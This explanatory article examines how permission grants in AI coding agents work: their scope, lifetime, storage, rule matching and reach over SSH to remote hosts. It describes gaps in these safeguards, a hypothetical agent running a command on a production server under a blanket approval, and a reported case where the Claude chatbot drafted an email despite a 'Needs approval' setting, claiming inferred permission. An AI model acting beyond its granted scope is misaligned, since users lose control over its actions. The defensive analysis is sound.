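# How far a permission grant reaches in AI coding agents: approvals across sessions, projects and remote hosts

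## What a permission grant in a coding agent is

A coding agent is a program in which a language model edits files and runs commands to carry out a software task. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub's Copilot CLI and the agents Microsoft builds into its code editor, Visual Studio Code (VS Code). The developer types a request such as "fix the failing tests", and the agent works on it, often on the developer's own machine and under their user account. Some of the agent's actions are hard to undo, so these programs stop and ask the developer before certain actions. A permission grant is the developer's approval for one or more of these actions to run. How much it covers depends on the tool and on the option the developer picked.

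### From request to action

The model in a coding agent produces text and cannot edit files or run commands by itself. Some of its text takes the form of a tool call, a request for one action such as editing a file or running a command. The surrounding program carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which then requests the next action, and so on until the task is done or the user interrupts. Anthropic calls this program the harness, so Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* makes the same distinction for Codex. One message from the user can lead to any number of tool calls. A session is the whole conversation, including its tool calls.

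Permission enters between the request and the action. For Claude Code, Anthropic documents six checks in a fixed order:

1. Hooks, which are scripts that the user or an organisation has installed, can refuse the call outright.
2. Deny rules block any call that matches a saved pattern.
3. Ask rules force a request for confirmation.
4. The permission mode, a session-wide setting, approves some kinds of action without asking.
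5. Allow rules let matching calls run.
6. If nothing has settled the matter, the harness requests a decision, which in an ordinary terminal session means a prompt on the screen.

A call runs, waits for the user, or is refused. Because the steps run in order, a deny rule blocks a call even in the mode that skips prompts. An allow rule that matches at step five ends the process before step six, so the developer can't judge that call. Each broad approval lets a group of later calls run without the developer's review.

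The tool with the widest reach is the shell, the program that reads and executes commands. GNU's *What is a shell?* describes a Unix shell as both a command interpreter and a programming language. It can take commands from a string of text as well as from a keyboard, so an agent can easily supply them. Unlike a file-editing tool, a shell can start any program on the machine. GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use* warns that a shell command can do anything the user's account can do, including deleting files, pushing code and making network requests.

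SSH is one of the programs a shell can start. OpenBSD's *ssh*, the manual for the OpenSSH client, describes it as a program for logging into a remote machine and executing commands there. If the user types a command after the machine's name, the remote host (a computer other than the one the user is working on) executes it. The harness on the laptop handles an `ssh` command as a shell command, just as it would an `npm` command, but the command given to `ssh` takes effect on the remote host.

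### Which actions, in which place, for how long

A grant's scope is which actions it covers, where it applies, and how long it lasts.

Tools give developers the most choice over actions. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* shows the prompt that Claude Code displays before running `npm test`, a common command for running a JavaScript project's tests. The developer can answer yes, or yes with no further questions for `npm test *`, which covers only the test command, with any arguments. Copilot CLI's equivalent is much wider because it approves the tool for the rest of the session. GitHub gives the example of a developer who picks this option when Copilot wants to delete one file with `rm`. That developer has also approved `rm -rf ./*`, which deletes nearly everything in the current folder. A blanket approval is wider still, covering a whole class of actions without naming each one. Starting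 Copilot CLI with `--allow-tool='shell'` approves every shell command, and so does listing `Bash` by itself in Claude Code's allow rules.

A per-action approval covers only one tool call, while a per-session approval lasts until the current run of the agent ends. In Copilot CLI, a plain "Yes" is per-action, so the next use of the same tool brings another prompt. Its session option expires when the run ends, and GitHub notes that Copilot will ask again even if the user later resumes the session. Other grants are saved as rules that last beyond the session.

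Place is harder to define, because it can mean where the agent is working when it makes the request or where the command takes effect. The tools mostly limit the first. Claude Code saves an approved shell command for one repository (a project's version-controlled folder), and Copilot CLI ties some saved approvals to the repository or the working directory. A saved approval for `ssh *` would apply only to sessions in that one project, but within those sessions it would cover every server the laptop can log into.

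For remote work, the relevant meaning of "context" is the environment, which consists of the place where an action takes effect and the identity used to reach it. The place may be a particular machine, a container (an isolated space for programs on a shared machine), a cluster or a cloud account. The identity matters because approving an administrator login to a server is very different from approving a guest login with read-only access. Per-context approval is consent that applies only in the environment for which the user gave it.

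An approval menu can be fully described without mentioning environments. Microsoft's *Your first agent session*, as of May 2026, names two dimensions for approving terminal commands in VS Code. The first is specificity, which can be the exact command, a command prefix or all commands. The second is how long the approval lasts, which can be this session, this workspace or always. "This workspace" means the project folder, not an environment.

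In the same tools, approvals for web requests do specify a destination. When a developer approves a web fetch in a Copilot session, the grant covers the host displayed. According to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, approving `https://example.com` does not cover a subdomain or the same address over unencrypted HTTP. In Copilot CLI, a permanent approval of a URL's domain covers that one domain across all the user's sessions. GitHub limits `--allow-tool='shell'` to the current session, but during that session the approval does not restrict which destinations shell commands can reach.

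How long a grant lasts is therefore independent of where it applies, so shortening a grant does not limit it to fewer places. A short session helps somewhat because it gives the agent less time to reach other machines, but it does not exclude any of them. People can easily misread "for this session" as "for what we are doing here" because a session starts in one folder on one laptop.

Per-context approval exists in some tools. Microsoft states that remote agent sessions in VS Code keep their own approvals, and that choosing "Always Allow" on a remote host does not change the settings on the developer's own machine. This separation applies when the agent session itself runs on the remote host, which is different from an agent on the laptop sending a command through `ssh`.

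### What approval does not do

An approval allows an action to run, but whether the action succeeds and how far its effects spread depend on other controls that people often confuse with approval.

A sandbox is a set of operating-system limits on the files and network addresses a command can reach, whether or not anyone approved the command. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex's sandbox mode determines what it can technically do, and a separate approval policy determines when it must ask. UT Austin's lecture slides *Permissions and sandboxing* describe the two as "what can it touch" and "when must it ask". In VS Code, a developer can turn off every prompt with the "Allow all" setting, but an enabled sandbox still restricts terminal commands.

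Defaults differ between tools, and the difference is large for SSH. Codex on a developer's machine starts with network access off and must ask before running a command that needs the network. Claude Code's sandbox, according to UT Austin, is off until the user turns it on. An `ssh` command would therefore bring up a prompt in a fresh Codex installation but run without one in a Claude Code session with a bare `Bash` rule. The Codex prompt appears because the command needs the network, so a package download would trigger it too. The UT Austin course has students switch network access on in Codex, noting that installs fail without it. If a sandbox on the laptop lets an SSH connection out, it does not restrict the remote command, which runs as a process on the server.

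Credentials determine what the other system will accept. With SSH, the usual credential is a pair of keys. The private key stays on the laptop, and the developer copies the public key into a file on the server that lists the keys allowed to log into that account. At login, as OpenBSD explains, the client proves that it has access to the private key, and the server checks the matching public key against the account, so no password is needed. This exchange doesn't identify who typed the command. An `ssh` process that the agent starts runs under the developer's account with the developer's key, so the server treats the login as the developer's.

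A deny rule against reading the folder that holds the key protects it only partly. According to the May 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, such rules cover Claude Code's own file tools and the file commands it recognises in the shell, including `cat`, but not other programs that open files themselves. (UT Austin's slides list `cat` as a way around the rule, but Anthropic's documentation is the better authority on this point.) The `ssh` client opens files itself, so the agent can presumably still use a key that it is not allowed to read.

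Among these controls, instructions to the model offer the weakest guarantee. They include what the developer types in the conversation and the contents of files such as `CLAUDE.md`, which Claude Code loads at the start of every session. Anthropic says that instructions shape what Claude tries to do but do not change what Claude Code allows. Its page on memory describes the contents of such files as ["context, not enforced configuration"](Anthropic).

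Writing "never touch production" there probably makes the model less likely to request an `ssh` command to a production server. If the model did request it and an allow rule matched, the command would still run.

### The laptop and the server

Suppose a developer is using a coding agent to fix tests on a laptop. The agent runs the tests, changes a line and runs them again, asking for approval each time. After a few rounds, the developer approves all shell commands for the session, an ordinary choice in the VS Code menu of May 2026 ("All commands" with "This session"). Forty minutes later, one test is still failing. To look for the cause, the agent uses an SSH key already on the laptop to run a command on a production server that real users depend on.

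No prompt appears because the grant covers every shell command, including this one. The laptop either has no sandbox or has one that allows network access. The server accepts the key, as it has every other time the developer logged in. Every control has worked as designed, but the only instruction in the conversation was to fix the tests, and it didn't mention servers.

The example depends on the blanket approval. If the developer had accepted only the narrower option in Claude Code's prompt, `npm test *`, the approval would not have covered the `ssh` command. Anthropic says that Claude Code offers a lasting option only when the prompt can show everything the option would allow. But people choose broad grants because they are tired of answering prompts, and a developer in the middle of a long debugging session is likely to choose one.

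By the wording of the grant, the developer consented to the command on the server. "All commands" contains no exception for `ssh`, and anyone who uses a shell for a living knows that it can reach other machines. GitHub is also explicit that its own session option allows Copilot to use the tool "in any way it thinks is appropriate".

It is much less clear what the developer was deciding at the time. The prompts had all been about running tests on a laptop, and the menu had no entry for other machines, so the developer was never asked whether the approval should cover the server. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents, starting from the premise that the right permission depends on the user and the context. They criticise two of the proposals for turning a user's run-time choices into lasting policy with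 no way to prevent or revert it, because this assumes that a one-time decision holds in all future circumstances. The criticism applies only partly here, since the developer knowingly picked the broad option and the approval ends with the session. Still, the harness applied the decision in different circumstances from those in which the developer made it.

The grant specifies which actions it covers (any shell command) and how long it lasts (until the session ends). It doesn't specify where the commands may run, so in practice it permits them everywhere. The dispute is over whether a developer who approved the grant agreed to that.

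## How long a grant lasts, where it is saved and what resets it

How long an answer to a permission prompt lasts depends on the tool and often on the kind of action. An approval of all shell commands for the session ends with that session. Other answers can last for months because the tool saves them to a settings file and reads that file at every start.

### What Claude Code remembers

Anthropic documents what "Yes, and don't ask again" gives for each kind of action in Claude Code:

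| Action | Does Claude Code ask first? | What "don't ask again" gives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading files | No, within the working directory | Not applicable |
| Running a shell command | Yes, except for a built-in set of read-only commands | Permanent approval for that command in that repository |
| Editing or creating a file | Yes, except for a few files such as Claude Code's own plans | Approval until the session ends |
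| Fetching a web page | Yes, except for a built-in list of documentation sites | Permanent approval for that domain in that repository |
| Searching the web | Yes | Permanent approval in that repository |

These lifetimes apply in Manual mode, where Claude Code asks the developer before most actions that change something. According to Anthropic, interactive sessions have started in auto mode since v2.1.283. In auto mode, an automated reviewer, which is a second model, decides whether to approve or block most of these tool calls in place of the user. A command that matches a narrow saved rule usually runs without a prompt in either mode.

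Approval for a shell command is permanent, while approval for file edits ends with the session, even though a shell command can do anything the developer's account can do and git can often undo file edits. A likely reason is that a saved shell rule names a particular command, whereas permission to edit covers whatever the model writes next.

Claude Code saves a permanent approval as a line in `.claude/settings.local.json`, at the root of the git repository. It reads this file in every later session anywhere in the repository, so a rule saved in one subdirectory also applies in the others. A worktree is a second working copy of the repository in its own folder, which developers use to work on two branches at once. The rule applies there too, because Claude Code uses the main copy's file instead of keeping a separate one for each worktree. When Claude Code first writes the file, it also tells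 git to ignore it, so the developer's approvals don't reach colleagues in a commit.

A rule for a whole repository can cover more than the developer intends. `npm test` runs whatever test script the current folder defines, and a large repository may hold dozens of packages with a different script in each. A developer who approves `npm test *` while working on one package approves all of those scripts, including any that colleagues write later. Approving a chain of commands can also save several rules at once, because Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part that needs approval, up to five.

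### The change of July 2026

In May 2026, Anthropic's table listed the lifetime of a shell approval as "Permanently per project directory and command". The current table replaces "project directory" with "repository". The behaviour also changed. Before v2.1.211, according to Anthropic, Claude Code kept the local settings file in the directory where the developer started the session. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.211* (2026), a third-party release log, dates that version to July 15, 2026, but does not include the new location in its list of changes.

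Suppose a repository has two folders, `api` and `web`. In June, a developer who started Claude Code in `api` and approved `npm test *` got a rule that applied only to sessions started in `api`, and was prompted again in `web`. In August, the same approval created a rule that covered both folders, because an update had widened the scope of such approvals.

Claude Code still applies approvals that an earlier version saved in a file in the starting directory, along with the rules in the file at the repository root. A developer who checks only the root file can therefore miss some of the rules in force.

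The old arrangement also still applies outside a git repository, on Windows, when the repository root is the user's home directory, or when another account owns the root folder. Two colleagues who give the same answer in the same project can therefore get grants of different reach if one uses a Mac and the other uses Windows.

### What the prompt offers

Claude Code doesn't offer the option to save a lasting rule when the prompt can't show everything the rule would allow. This keeps a saved rule from covering more than the prompt showed. A developer who still wants one has to write it by hand in `/permissions`, the dialog that lists all rules.

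The safeguard works on the text of commands. An option labelled `npm test *` shows the developer which commands will match, but not what each package's test script does. The same limit would apply to any command whose effect depends on where it runs.

Before answering a Claude Code permission prompt, a developer can move to "Yes" or "No" and press `Tab` to attach a comment for the model, such as a reason for refusing. In versions before v2.1.235, pressing `Shift+Tab` inside the comment field of a file prompt selected the option that approves the action for the rest of the session. Anthropic says that Claude Code then granted the approval and discarded the comment. By that description, a developer who was typing a reason for refusing an edit could have approved it, and later edits, by pressing a shortcut that people commonly use to go back.

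The fault affected file prompts, where approval ends with the session, so it left no permanent rule. `Shift+Tab` now closes the field. When no prompt is open, the same key switches Claude Code's permission mode. Anthropic warns that it also approves a plan when Claude Code is showing one for approval.

### How other tools store the same answer

VS Code lets users choose more directly how long an approval lasts. In a Copilot session with manual permissions, the default action is "Allow Once". A menu also offers approval "in this Session" or "Always Allow" for the command, site or path shown. Microsoft says that "Always Allow" remains in effect after a restart and applies to future sessions on the same machine. For terminal commands and web requests, VS Code saves the approval in the developer's user settings, which apply in every project.

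This makes a lasting shell approval wider in VS Code than in Claude Code, where it applies only within the repository. VS Code's May 2026 menu also had a "this workspace" option, but it is now available only in sessions that run on the older Local harness, which Microsoft plans to remove in February 2027. Developers who move to the Copilot harness will have to choose between a grant for one session and one for every project on the machine.

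Unlike Claude Code's edit prompt, VS Code offers lasting approvals for a file or folder. But its approvals are also more precise in scope. It handles reading and editing separately, and the folder option reaches no further than the nearest git repository.

OpenAI's Codex gives developers presets that cover many actions at once. In its direct integration with VS Code, the default preset lets Codex edit files in the workspace and run routine local commands, but requires it to ask before using the internet or anything outside the workspace. A second preset sends those requests to an automated reviewer, and a third, "Full Access", lets Codex proceed without asking. Michael and Roesner, who tried the Codex desktop app in mid-2026, found that automated review was off by default and that users who turned it on could turn it off at any time. It applied to every tool in the session, so they could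 not enable it for one tool and keep manual prompts for another.

Tools also differ in whether permissions survive when a developer reopens an old session. GitHub's Copilot CLI requires approval again. In Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for general office work, Michael and Roesner found that a new session starts without earlier permissions, but an old session stays in the app's history and regains its permissions when the user returns to it. A grant "for this session" is therefore open-ended in Cowork.

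| Tool and grant | How long it lasts | Where it applies | Where the tool keeps it | How to withdraw it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, shell command | Permanently | One repository, with its subdirectories and worktrees | `.claude/settings.local.json`, usually at the repository root | Remove the rule in `/permissions` |
| Claude Code, file edits | Until the session ends | The current session | Not in a settings file | End the session |
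| VS Code with Copilot, "in this Session" | Until the session ends | The command, site or path on display | With the session | End the session; for a command, a rule that requires approval also overrides it |
| VS Code with Copilot, "Always Allow" for a command or site | Permanently | All projects on that machine | User settings | Edit the setting, or run `Chat: Reset Tool Confirmations` |
| Copilot CLI, session option | Until the run ends, even if the user resumes the session | The current run | Nowhere after the run | End the run |
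| Codex, automated review | Until the user turns it off | All tools in the session | A setting in the app | Turn the setting off |
| Claude Cowork, folder access | As long as the old session exists | The chosen folder, within that session | With the session | No control in the app, by Michael and Roesner's account |

The places in the table are folders, repositories and sessions, plus the sites named in web approvals. No entry describes a server, a cluster or a cloud account.

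### When settings disagree

A developer's own approvals are only one source of rules. Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence* lists five levels for Claude Code, from strongest to weakest:

1. Managed settings, which an organisation sends to its developers' machines.
2. Settings on the command line, for one session.
3. The project's local file, which holds the developer's saved approvals for that project.
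4. The project's shared file, `.claude/settings.json`, which a team can commit to the repository.
5. The user's own file in the home directory, which applies in every project.

For a setting with one value, such as which model to use, Claude Code uses the value from the highest-priority level that sets it. For permission rules, it combines the lists from all levels, so leaving a rule out of a higher-priority file does not cancel it in a lower-priority one. If a developer allows `Bash(npm test *)` in the home-directory file, the rule keeps applying in every project, whatever the project's own allow list contains.

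A developer can stop a command that a file allows by deleting the rule from that file or by adding an ask or deny rule at any level. Claude Code checks deny and ask rules before allow rules, so the stricter rule applies at whatever level it is set. This explains a problem covered in Anthropic's troubleshooting advice, where prompts continue after a developer picks "don't ask again". That choice saves an allow rule, but the team or organisation has an ask rule for the same tool, which takes effect first.

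Where an approval is saved also depends on where the developer gives it. In the terminal, Claude Code saves approvals only to the developer's local file. Its VS Code extension lets the developer choose the file, including the project's shared file. If the developer chooses the shared file and commits it, the approval applies to the whole team.

### Changing the mode

Switching permission modes leaves saved rules in their files but can change whether they take effect. In Claude Code's `bypassPermissions` mode, allow rules have no effect because the mode already skips nearly all prompts. When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends the broadest allow rules, then restores them when the session leaves.

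Developers can change the permission mode while answering a prompt about something else. In Manual mode, Claude Code's prompt for a shell command can include "Yes, and switch to auto mode", which approves the command and changes how the session handles everything after it. Similarly, when Claude Code finishes a plan, the first option both approves the plan and moves the session to auto mode. If the developer made `bypassPermissions` available at launch, that option moves the session to `bypassPermissions` instead, and its label shows this in capitals.

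Claude Code puts one firm limit on such switches. A session can enter `bypassPermissions` only if the developer enabled that mode at the start, so a developer tired of prompts cannot switch to it partway through an ordinary session. Claude Code shows a warning the first time a developer starts an interactive session this way. It then records the developer's acceptance in the home-directory settings file and skips the warning in later sessions. That acceptance is also a lasting grant, because the warning returns only if the developer edits the file.

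In VS Code, the permission level belongs to the chat session, and the developer can change it at any time. `/yolo` turns approvals off, and `/disableYolo` restores the session's default. In VS Code's Agents window, however, a session in a separate worktree always runs with "Allow all" and shows no approval prompts, which may surprise a developer who chose isolation out of caution. The worktree keeps the agent's edits apart from the developer's working copy, but it does not by itself stop commands from affecting the rest of the machine.

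### Moving to a new folder

Opening another project partly resets permissions, because a developer's local approvals stay in the old project. Cloning the same repository again has the same effect, because Git ignores the local settings file that holds those approvals, so the new clone starts without them. But a new worktree of the same repository inherits every saved rule.

A cloud session, in which Claude Code runs on a fresh clone on another machine, also starts without the developer's personal and local settings. It can still load rules that the team committed, if the session has only one repository and isn't a thread in one of Claude's cloud projects.

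Anthropic says that Claude Code shows a workspace trust dialog when a developer starts an interactive session in an unfamiliar folder, and normally saves the answer for that directory. The repository's deny and ask rules apply immediately, but its allow rules take effect only after the developer trusts the folder. This is sensible because a permission written by a stranger might do much more harm than a restriction.

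Trusting the folder then activates all of the committed allow rules at once. A developer who joins a project and accepts the dialog inherits approvals that colleagues chose, perhaps on different machines with access to different servers. The allow rules in the developer's own local file apply without this step as long as git doesn't track the file. If someone has committed it, Claude Code requires the folder to be trusted first, as it does for the shared file.

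### What an administrator can override

An organisation can take many of these choices away from the developer. Managed settings override every other level, though Anthropic notes a few exceptions where a stricter value from a lower level still applies. By default, the organisation's allow rules are added to the developer's own. An administrator can turn off this merging with `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly`, and the developer's saved approvals then remain in the file but have no effect.

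Administrators can also disable auto mode and `bypassPermissions`. If they disable auto mode while a session is using it, Claude Code now leaves auto mode when the new policy reaches the session. Before v2.1.251, the session stayed in auto mode until it ended.

VS Code keeps a blocked permission level visible in the menu but disables it. An organisation can set the level at which new sessions start, but developers can still switch to any other permitted level, so an administrator who wants to rule out "Allow all" has to block it. When an organisation uses Copilot's managed settings, VS Code also disables its Claude and Codex harnesses, whose separate permission modes would otherwise let developers bypass the policy.

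### What a repository may not switch on

Claude Code ignores `auto` and `bypassPermissions` as starting modes in a project's shared and local settings files, and accepts them only from the user, the command line or the organisation. Anyone who can commit to a repository can edit its shared file. If that file could set these modes, a stranger could publish a project that turns off permission prompts as soon as a developer opens it. The rule presumably covers the local file because it is in the same folder and someone could commit it.

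Claude Code added this protection recently, in v2.1.257, and before that it accepted `bypassPermissions` from any settings file. Cloud sessions ignore the value in all settings files, which Anthropic says is so that a repository's checked-in settings can't start a session that skips permission checks. In release notes from August 2026, Anthropic (2026) describes the same principle for Remote Control, which lets users steer a session from another device. A repository can turn off Remote Control's automatic connection but can no longer turn it on.

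A repository's project file can still set other starting modes, including `acceptEdits`. In that mode, Claude Code edits files in the working directory and runs common file commands there, such as `mv` and `rm`, without asking.

According to the documentation, if a project file specifies `auto`, Claude Code ignores the value and uses its built-in default, even if the developer's own settings specify Manual mode. The built-in default for interactive sessions is now auto mode. Read literally, this means a repository can still override a developer's choice of Manual mode by specifying a mode it is not allowed to set. However, the same page elsewhere describes a session with this setting starting in Manual mode, so the text may not have been updated for the new default. Developers who rely on Manual mode can avoid this uncertainty by setting it on the command line, which takes priority over the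 settings files.

### Taking a grant back

Saving a grant takes one keypress, but withdrawing it requires knowing more about the tool. In Claude Code, `/permissions` lists every rule and the file that contains it. A developer can open the list while the agent is working, and Anthropic says a removal takes effect from the next tool call. Before v2.1.234, Claude Code did not run `/permissions` until the agent had finished its turn, so a developer who noticed a bad rule in use had to interrupt the agent.

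VS Code has one command for reviewing approvals and another for clearing all saved approvals. A developer can also override a session approval with a terminal rule that requires confirmation, because the rule takes precedence.

Researchers have given less attention to revoking permissions than to granting them. Between April and early June 2026, Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposed systems, 12 of them from preprints, and found only six that clearly let users change or revoke permissions after first setting them. Two of the six, IsolateGPT and MiniScope, allow changes only between sessions, so users can't revoke a permission partway through one.

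The count may be somewhat unfair to the research. A prototype that tests a new way of enforcing rules may lack an editing screen because its designers were studying something else, and adding one could be easy. That excuse is weaker for the two proposals mentioned earlier that turn a user's answers into lasting rules.

Most of the five commercial agents in the survey (the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat mode, ChatGPT's agent mode and Codex) did better than the research systems at letting users change permissions later. Cowork was the clearest exception, because the researchers found no way to permanently revoke its access to a folder except by uninstalling the app or through an operating system control, where one exists.

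They found a less obvious problem in the Claude chatbot, which has three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, Claude created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log showed that the request was marked as requiring no approval. When they asked why, Claude answered that it had inferred permission from their prompt. A user who switches from "Always allow" back to "Needs approval" may therefore still not be asked every time. Only "Blocked" would reliably revoke the grant.

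In ChatGPT's chat mode, the researchers had to approve every action that fell under a permission policy and found no way to approve actions in advance. In agent mode, which works through a remote browser, they could not set permissions at all, and ChatGPT opened Gmail without the approval it needed in chat mode. In Michael and Roesner's view, commercial agents tend to offer either frequent prompts or an automated reviewer that users can barely inspect or control.

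Their findings apply only partly to coding agents. Codex was the only coding agent among the five, and the researchers did not test Claude Code's saved rules or VS Code's approval menus. They could not see inside the commercial products, so they inferred the rules from each agent's behavior. The tests ended in early June, before Claude Code widened its saved approvals to the whole repository.

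## How a saved rule is matched to a later command

When a developer permanently approves `npm test *`, Claude Code saves the rule `Bash(npm test *)`. `Bash` is the tool that runs shell commands, and the text in parentheses is a pattern. Each time the model requests a shell command, Claude Code compares the command's text with the saved patterns.

A pattern without an asterisk matches one exact command. An asterisk stands for any text, including spaces, so it can match several words. `Bash(ls *)` matches `ls -la` but not `lsof`, a different program, because the space before the asterisk is part of the pattern. The pattern also matches `ls` by itself. Anthropic makes this exception only for patterns that end in a space and an asterisk and contain no other asterisk.

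### From command to decision

Suppose the model requests `timeout 30 npm test && git push origin main`. This runs the tests with a 30-second limit and, if they pass, sends the work to the main branch of the shared repository. The developer has an allow rule, `Bash(npm test *)`, and an ask rule, `Bash(git push *)`. In Manual mode, Claude Code handles the request like this:

1. It splits the command at the operators that join shell commands, such as `&&`, `;` and `|`. This leaves `timeout 30 npm test` and `git push origin main`.
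2. It strips certain wrappers, which are programs that run another command under some condition. `timeout` is one of them, so the first part becomes `npm test`.
3. It checks the parts against the deny rules. A match on either part would block the command, but there is none.
4. It checks the ask rules. `git push origin main` matches, so Claude Code prompts the developer.
5. Without the ask rule, it would check the allow rules. Every part must match one, or belong to a built-in set of read-only commands such as `ls` and `grep`. The push does neither.
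6. Because nothing has approved the whole command, Claude Code would prompt anyway.

The ask rule makes no difference here, but it would if the developer later allowed `Bash(git *)`. It also forces a prompt in auto mode, where an automated reviewer would otherwise decide.

Claude Code can refuse a command that matches no rule instead of prompting the user. In `dontAsk` mode, it refuses any call that would otherwise need a prompt. The `denyInsteadOfPrompting` setting, which Anthropic added in November 2026, does much the same in terminal sessions.

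Claude Code applies allow rules more strictly than deny rules. When several commands are joined into one, an allow rule must cover every part, while a deny rule needs to match only one. If a command starts by setting an environment variable, deny rules still apply, but allow rules apply only if Claude Code treats that variable as safe. An allow rule for a command doesn't cover a file that receives the command's output, so Claude Code checks that file separately.

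Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.246 Major Updates* (2026) reports that Claude Code now always asks for approval of malformed commands that end in `&&` or `||`, and warns that some commands that used to run under an allow rule may start to prompt.

### Why a narrow allow rule can't override a broad deny rule

Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match even if a later rule is more specific. In Anthropic's example, a deny rule for `Bash(aws *)` covers every command of Amazon's cloud client, while an allow rule for `Bash(aws s3 ls)` covers only a command that lists stored files. Claude Code still blocks the listing command because the deny rule matches first.

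This makes exceptions awkward. A developer might want the agent to check a staging (test) server but stay off all the others. Denying `Bash(ssh *)` and allowing `Bash(ssh staging uptime)` would block the staging check too. If the developer changed the deny rule to an ask rule, Claude Code would still prompt for the staging check. In Manual mode, the developer can instead save only the narrow allow rule, and Claude Code will ask about every other `ssh` command because no rule matches it. In `dontAsk` mode, with the same rule, Claude Code would run the staging check and block every other `ssh` command.

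An advantage of the fixed order is that no allow rule, however specific, can override a team's ban on a command. Anthropic permits some exceptions for files. A deny list containing `Read(*.env)` followed by `Read(!sample.env)` blocks every `.env` file except `sample.env`. Anthropic describes no equivalent for shell commands.

Claude Code hasn't always followed this order. According to its November 2026 release notes, it now refuses a command covered by a broad deny rule even if the session has an ask rule for that exact command, whereas previously it asked. Yurukusa reports a more serious case in *6 Claude Code Permission Traps I Found Answering GitHub Issues This Week*, in which allowing `Bash(*)` stopped an ask rule for `rm` from prompting. That contradicts the current documentation and may have been a bug in an older version. A developer who depends on an ask rule can test it with a harmless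 command.

### Four rules for SSH

Anthropic gives no examples for SSH, but its general rules for patterns show what an SSH rule should cover. The table uses `uptime`, which reports how long a machine has been running, or when it started if given the option `-s`.

| Allow rule | Hosts it covers | Remote commands it covers | Harmless commands it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `Bash(*)` | All | All, along with every local shell command | None |
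| `Bash(ssh *)` | All | All | `scp web1:app.log .`, which copies a log file using a different program |
| `Bash(ssh * uptime *)` | All | Any that include the word `uptime` followed by more text | `ssh web1 uptime` |
| `Bash(ssh web1 uptime)` | `web1` only | `uptime` with no options | `ssh web1 uptime -s` and `ssh web2 uptime` |

The rule `Bash(ssh * uptime *)` doesn't cover the simplest form of the command it was meant to allow. Yurukusa describes a user with this rule whose agent could run `ssh host uptime -s` without asking but needed approval for `ssh host uptime`. Yurukusa's article attributes this to the trailing asterisk, which must match at least one character. According to Anthropic, that is true only because this pattern has two asterisks.

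The rule also fails to limit the host or the program, because its first asterisk matches the host and anything else before `uptime`. For example, `ssh web1 grep uptime notes.txt` would match, although it only searches a file for the word "uptime".

In May 2026, Anthropic's documentation included `Bash(git * main)`, a pattern with this weakness, in a sample list of allow rules. The asterisk stands for any git subcommand and its options. Claude Code has warned about this rule at startup since v2.1.246, released in August. Anthropic now advises putting the asterisk after the subcommand, the word that determines what the program does. It doesn't say whether the warning also appears for SSH rules, where a host name usually takes the subcommand's place.

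An SSH rule limits the host only if it contains the host's name. `Bash(ssh web1 *)` allows any remote command, but only on `web1`, which is probably close to what a developer means by "you can work on web1".

The rule matches the name `web1`, but SSH settings on the laptop can determine which address and account that name stands for. If someone changes those settings, the same rule can apply to a different machine or account. Writing the account into the rule, as in `Bash(ssh deploy@web1 uptime)`, makes the account explicit, but the rule then doesn't match the shorter `ssh web1 uptime`.

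Claude Code matches web addresses much more precisely than shell commands. For a `WebFetch` rule, it compares the host name in the URL with the domain in the rule. `WebFetch(domain:example.*)` matches `example.org` but not `example.evil.com`, because an asterisk in that position can't match text across a dot. An asterisk in a shell rule has no such limit. Anthropic documents no rule type that treats an SSH host as a separate field.

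### The cost of narrow rules

Exact rules are easy to understand, but they often miss commands the developer would approve. In one of Yurukusa's examples, Claude ran `git -C /path status` to check the status of another folder, and a rule for `git status` didn't match because of the extra option before `status`. Developers who write rules based on their own habits can easily overlook such variations.

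Anthropic calls patterns intended to restrict a command's arguments "fragile". Its example, `Bash(curl http://github.com/ *)`, is meant to allow downloads from GitHub, but it doesn't match addresses that start with `https` or commands that put an option before the address.

Each command that no saved rule matches triggers another prompt, which makes a broad rule tempting. *Stop asking me* (2026), a developer's guide to using Claude Code with fewer interruptions, notes that `Bash(*)` also covers production deployments and suggests deny rules for readers who want to control them. The developer instead relies on Claude Code not to deploy unless explicitly asked.

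An ask rule would suit most readers better, since a deny rule also blocks deployments they want. Relying on the model to avoid unwanted deployments is weaker than either rule. According to the guide, `Bash(*)` doesn't cover tools that connect Claude Code to services such as Slack or Gmail, which need their own rules.

### What Anthropic doesn't explain about SSH

In `ssh web1 uptime && df -h`, the laptop's shell treats `&&` as the end of the SSH command, so `uptime` runs on the server and `df -h`, which reports free disk space, runs on the laptop. Claude Code also splits the command there and checks the two parts separately.

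The quotation marks in `ssh web1 'uptime && df -h'` make the laptop's shell pass everything inside them to `ssh`, so both commands run on the server. Anthropic doesn't explain how Claude Code matches rules against the quoted text. It says that deny and ask rules also apply to commands nested in structures such as loops, but all its examples are structures that the local shell runs.

Claude Code probably treats the remote command as part of the text of the `ssh` command. `ssh` isn't one of the wrappers it strips before matching, so an allow rule for `uptime` should not approve `ssh web1 uptime`. This keeps approvals for local commands from automatically covering servers.

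The same reading applies to deny rules, so a developer shouldn't assume that a rule denying `rm`, which deletes files, also protects files on a server. To block SSH commands, a deny rule should name `ssh` itself.

Anthropic also doesn't document which rule the prompt offers to save for an SSH command. For `npm test`, the prompt offers `npm test *`, which keeps the program and its subcommand. If Claude Code kept the first two words of `ssh web1 uptime`, it would offer `ssh web1 *`, which is limited to one host. If it kept only the program's name, it would offer `ssh *`, which covers every server. It might also offer to save the exact command, or offer no lasting option at all.

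The rule an approval option saves can range from allowing one harmless command to allowing anything on any server, so a developer should read the option's label before accepting it. If the option is too broad, they can write a narrower rule by hand.

### Programs that run other programs

Some allow rules name a single program but come close to approving every shell command. `Bash(python *)` lets the agent run any Python code, which can delete files, use the network or start other programs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) calls interpreter rules like this "essentially equivalent in practice" to allowing any shell command, and 43% of active terminal users had such a rule in June 2026.

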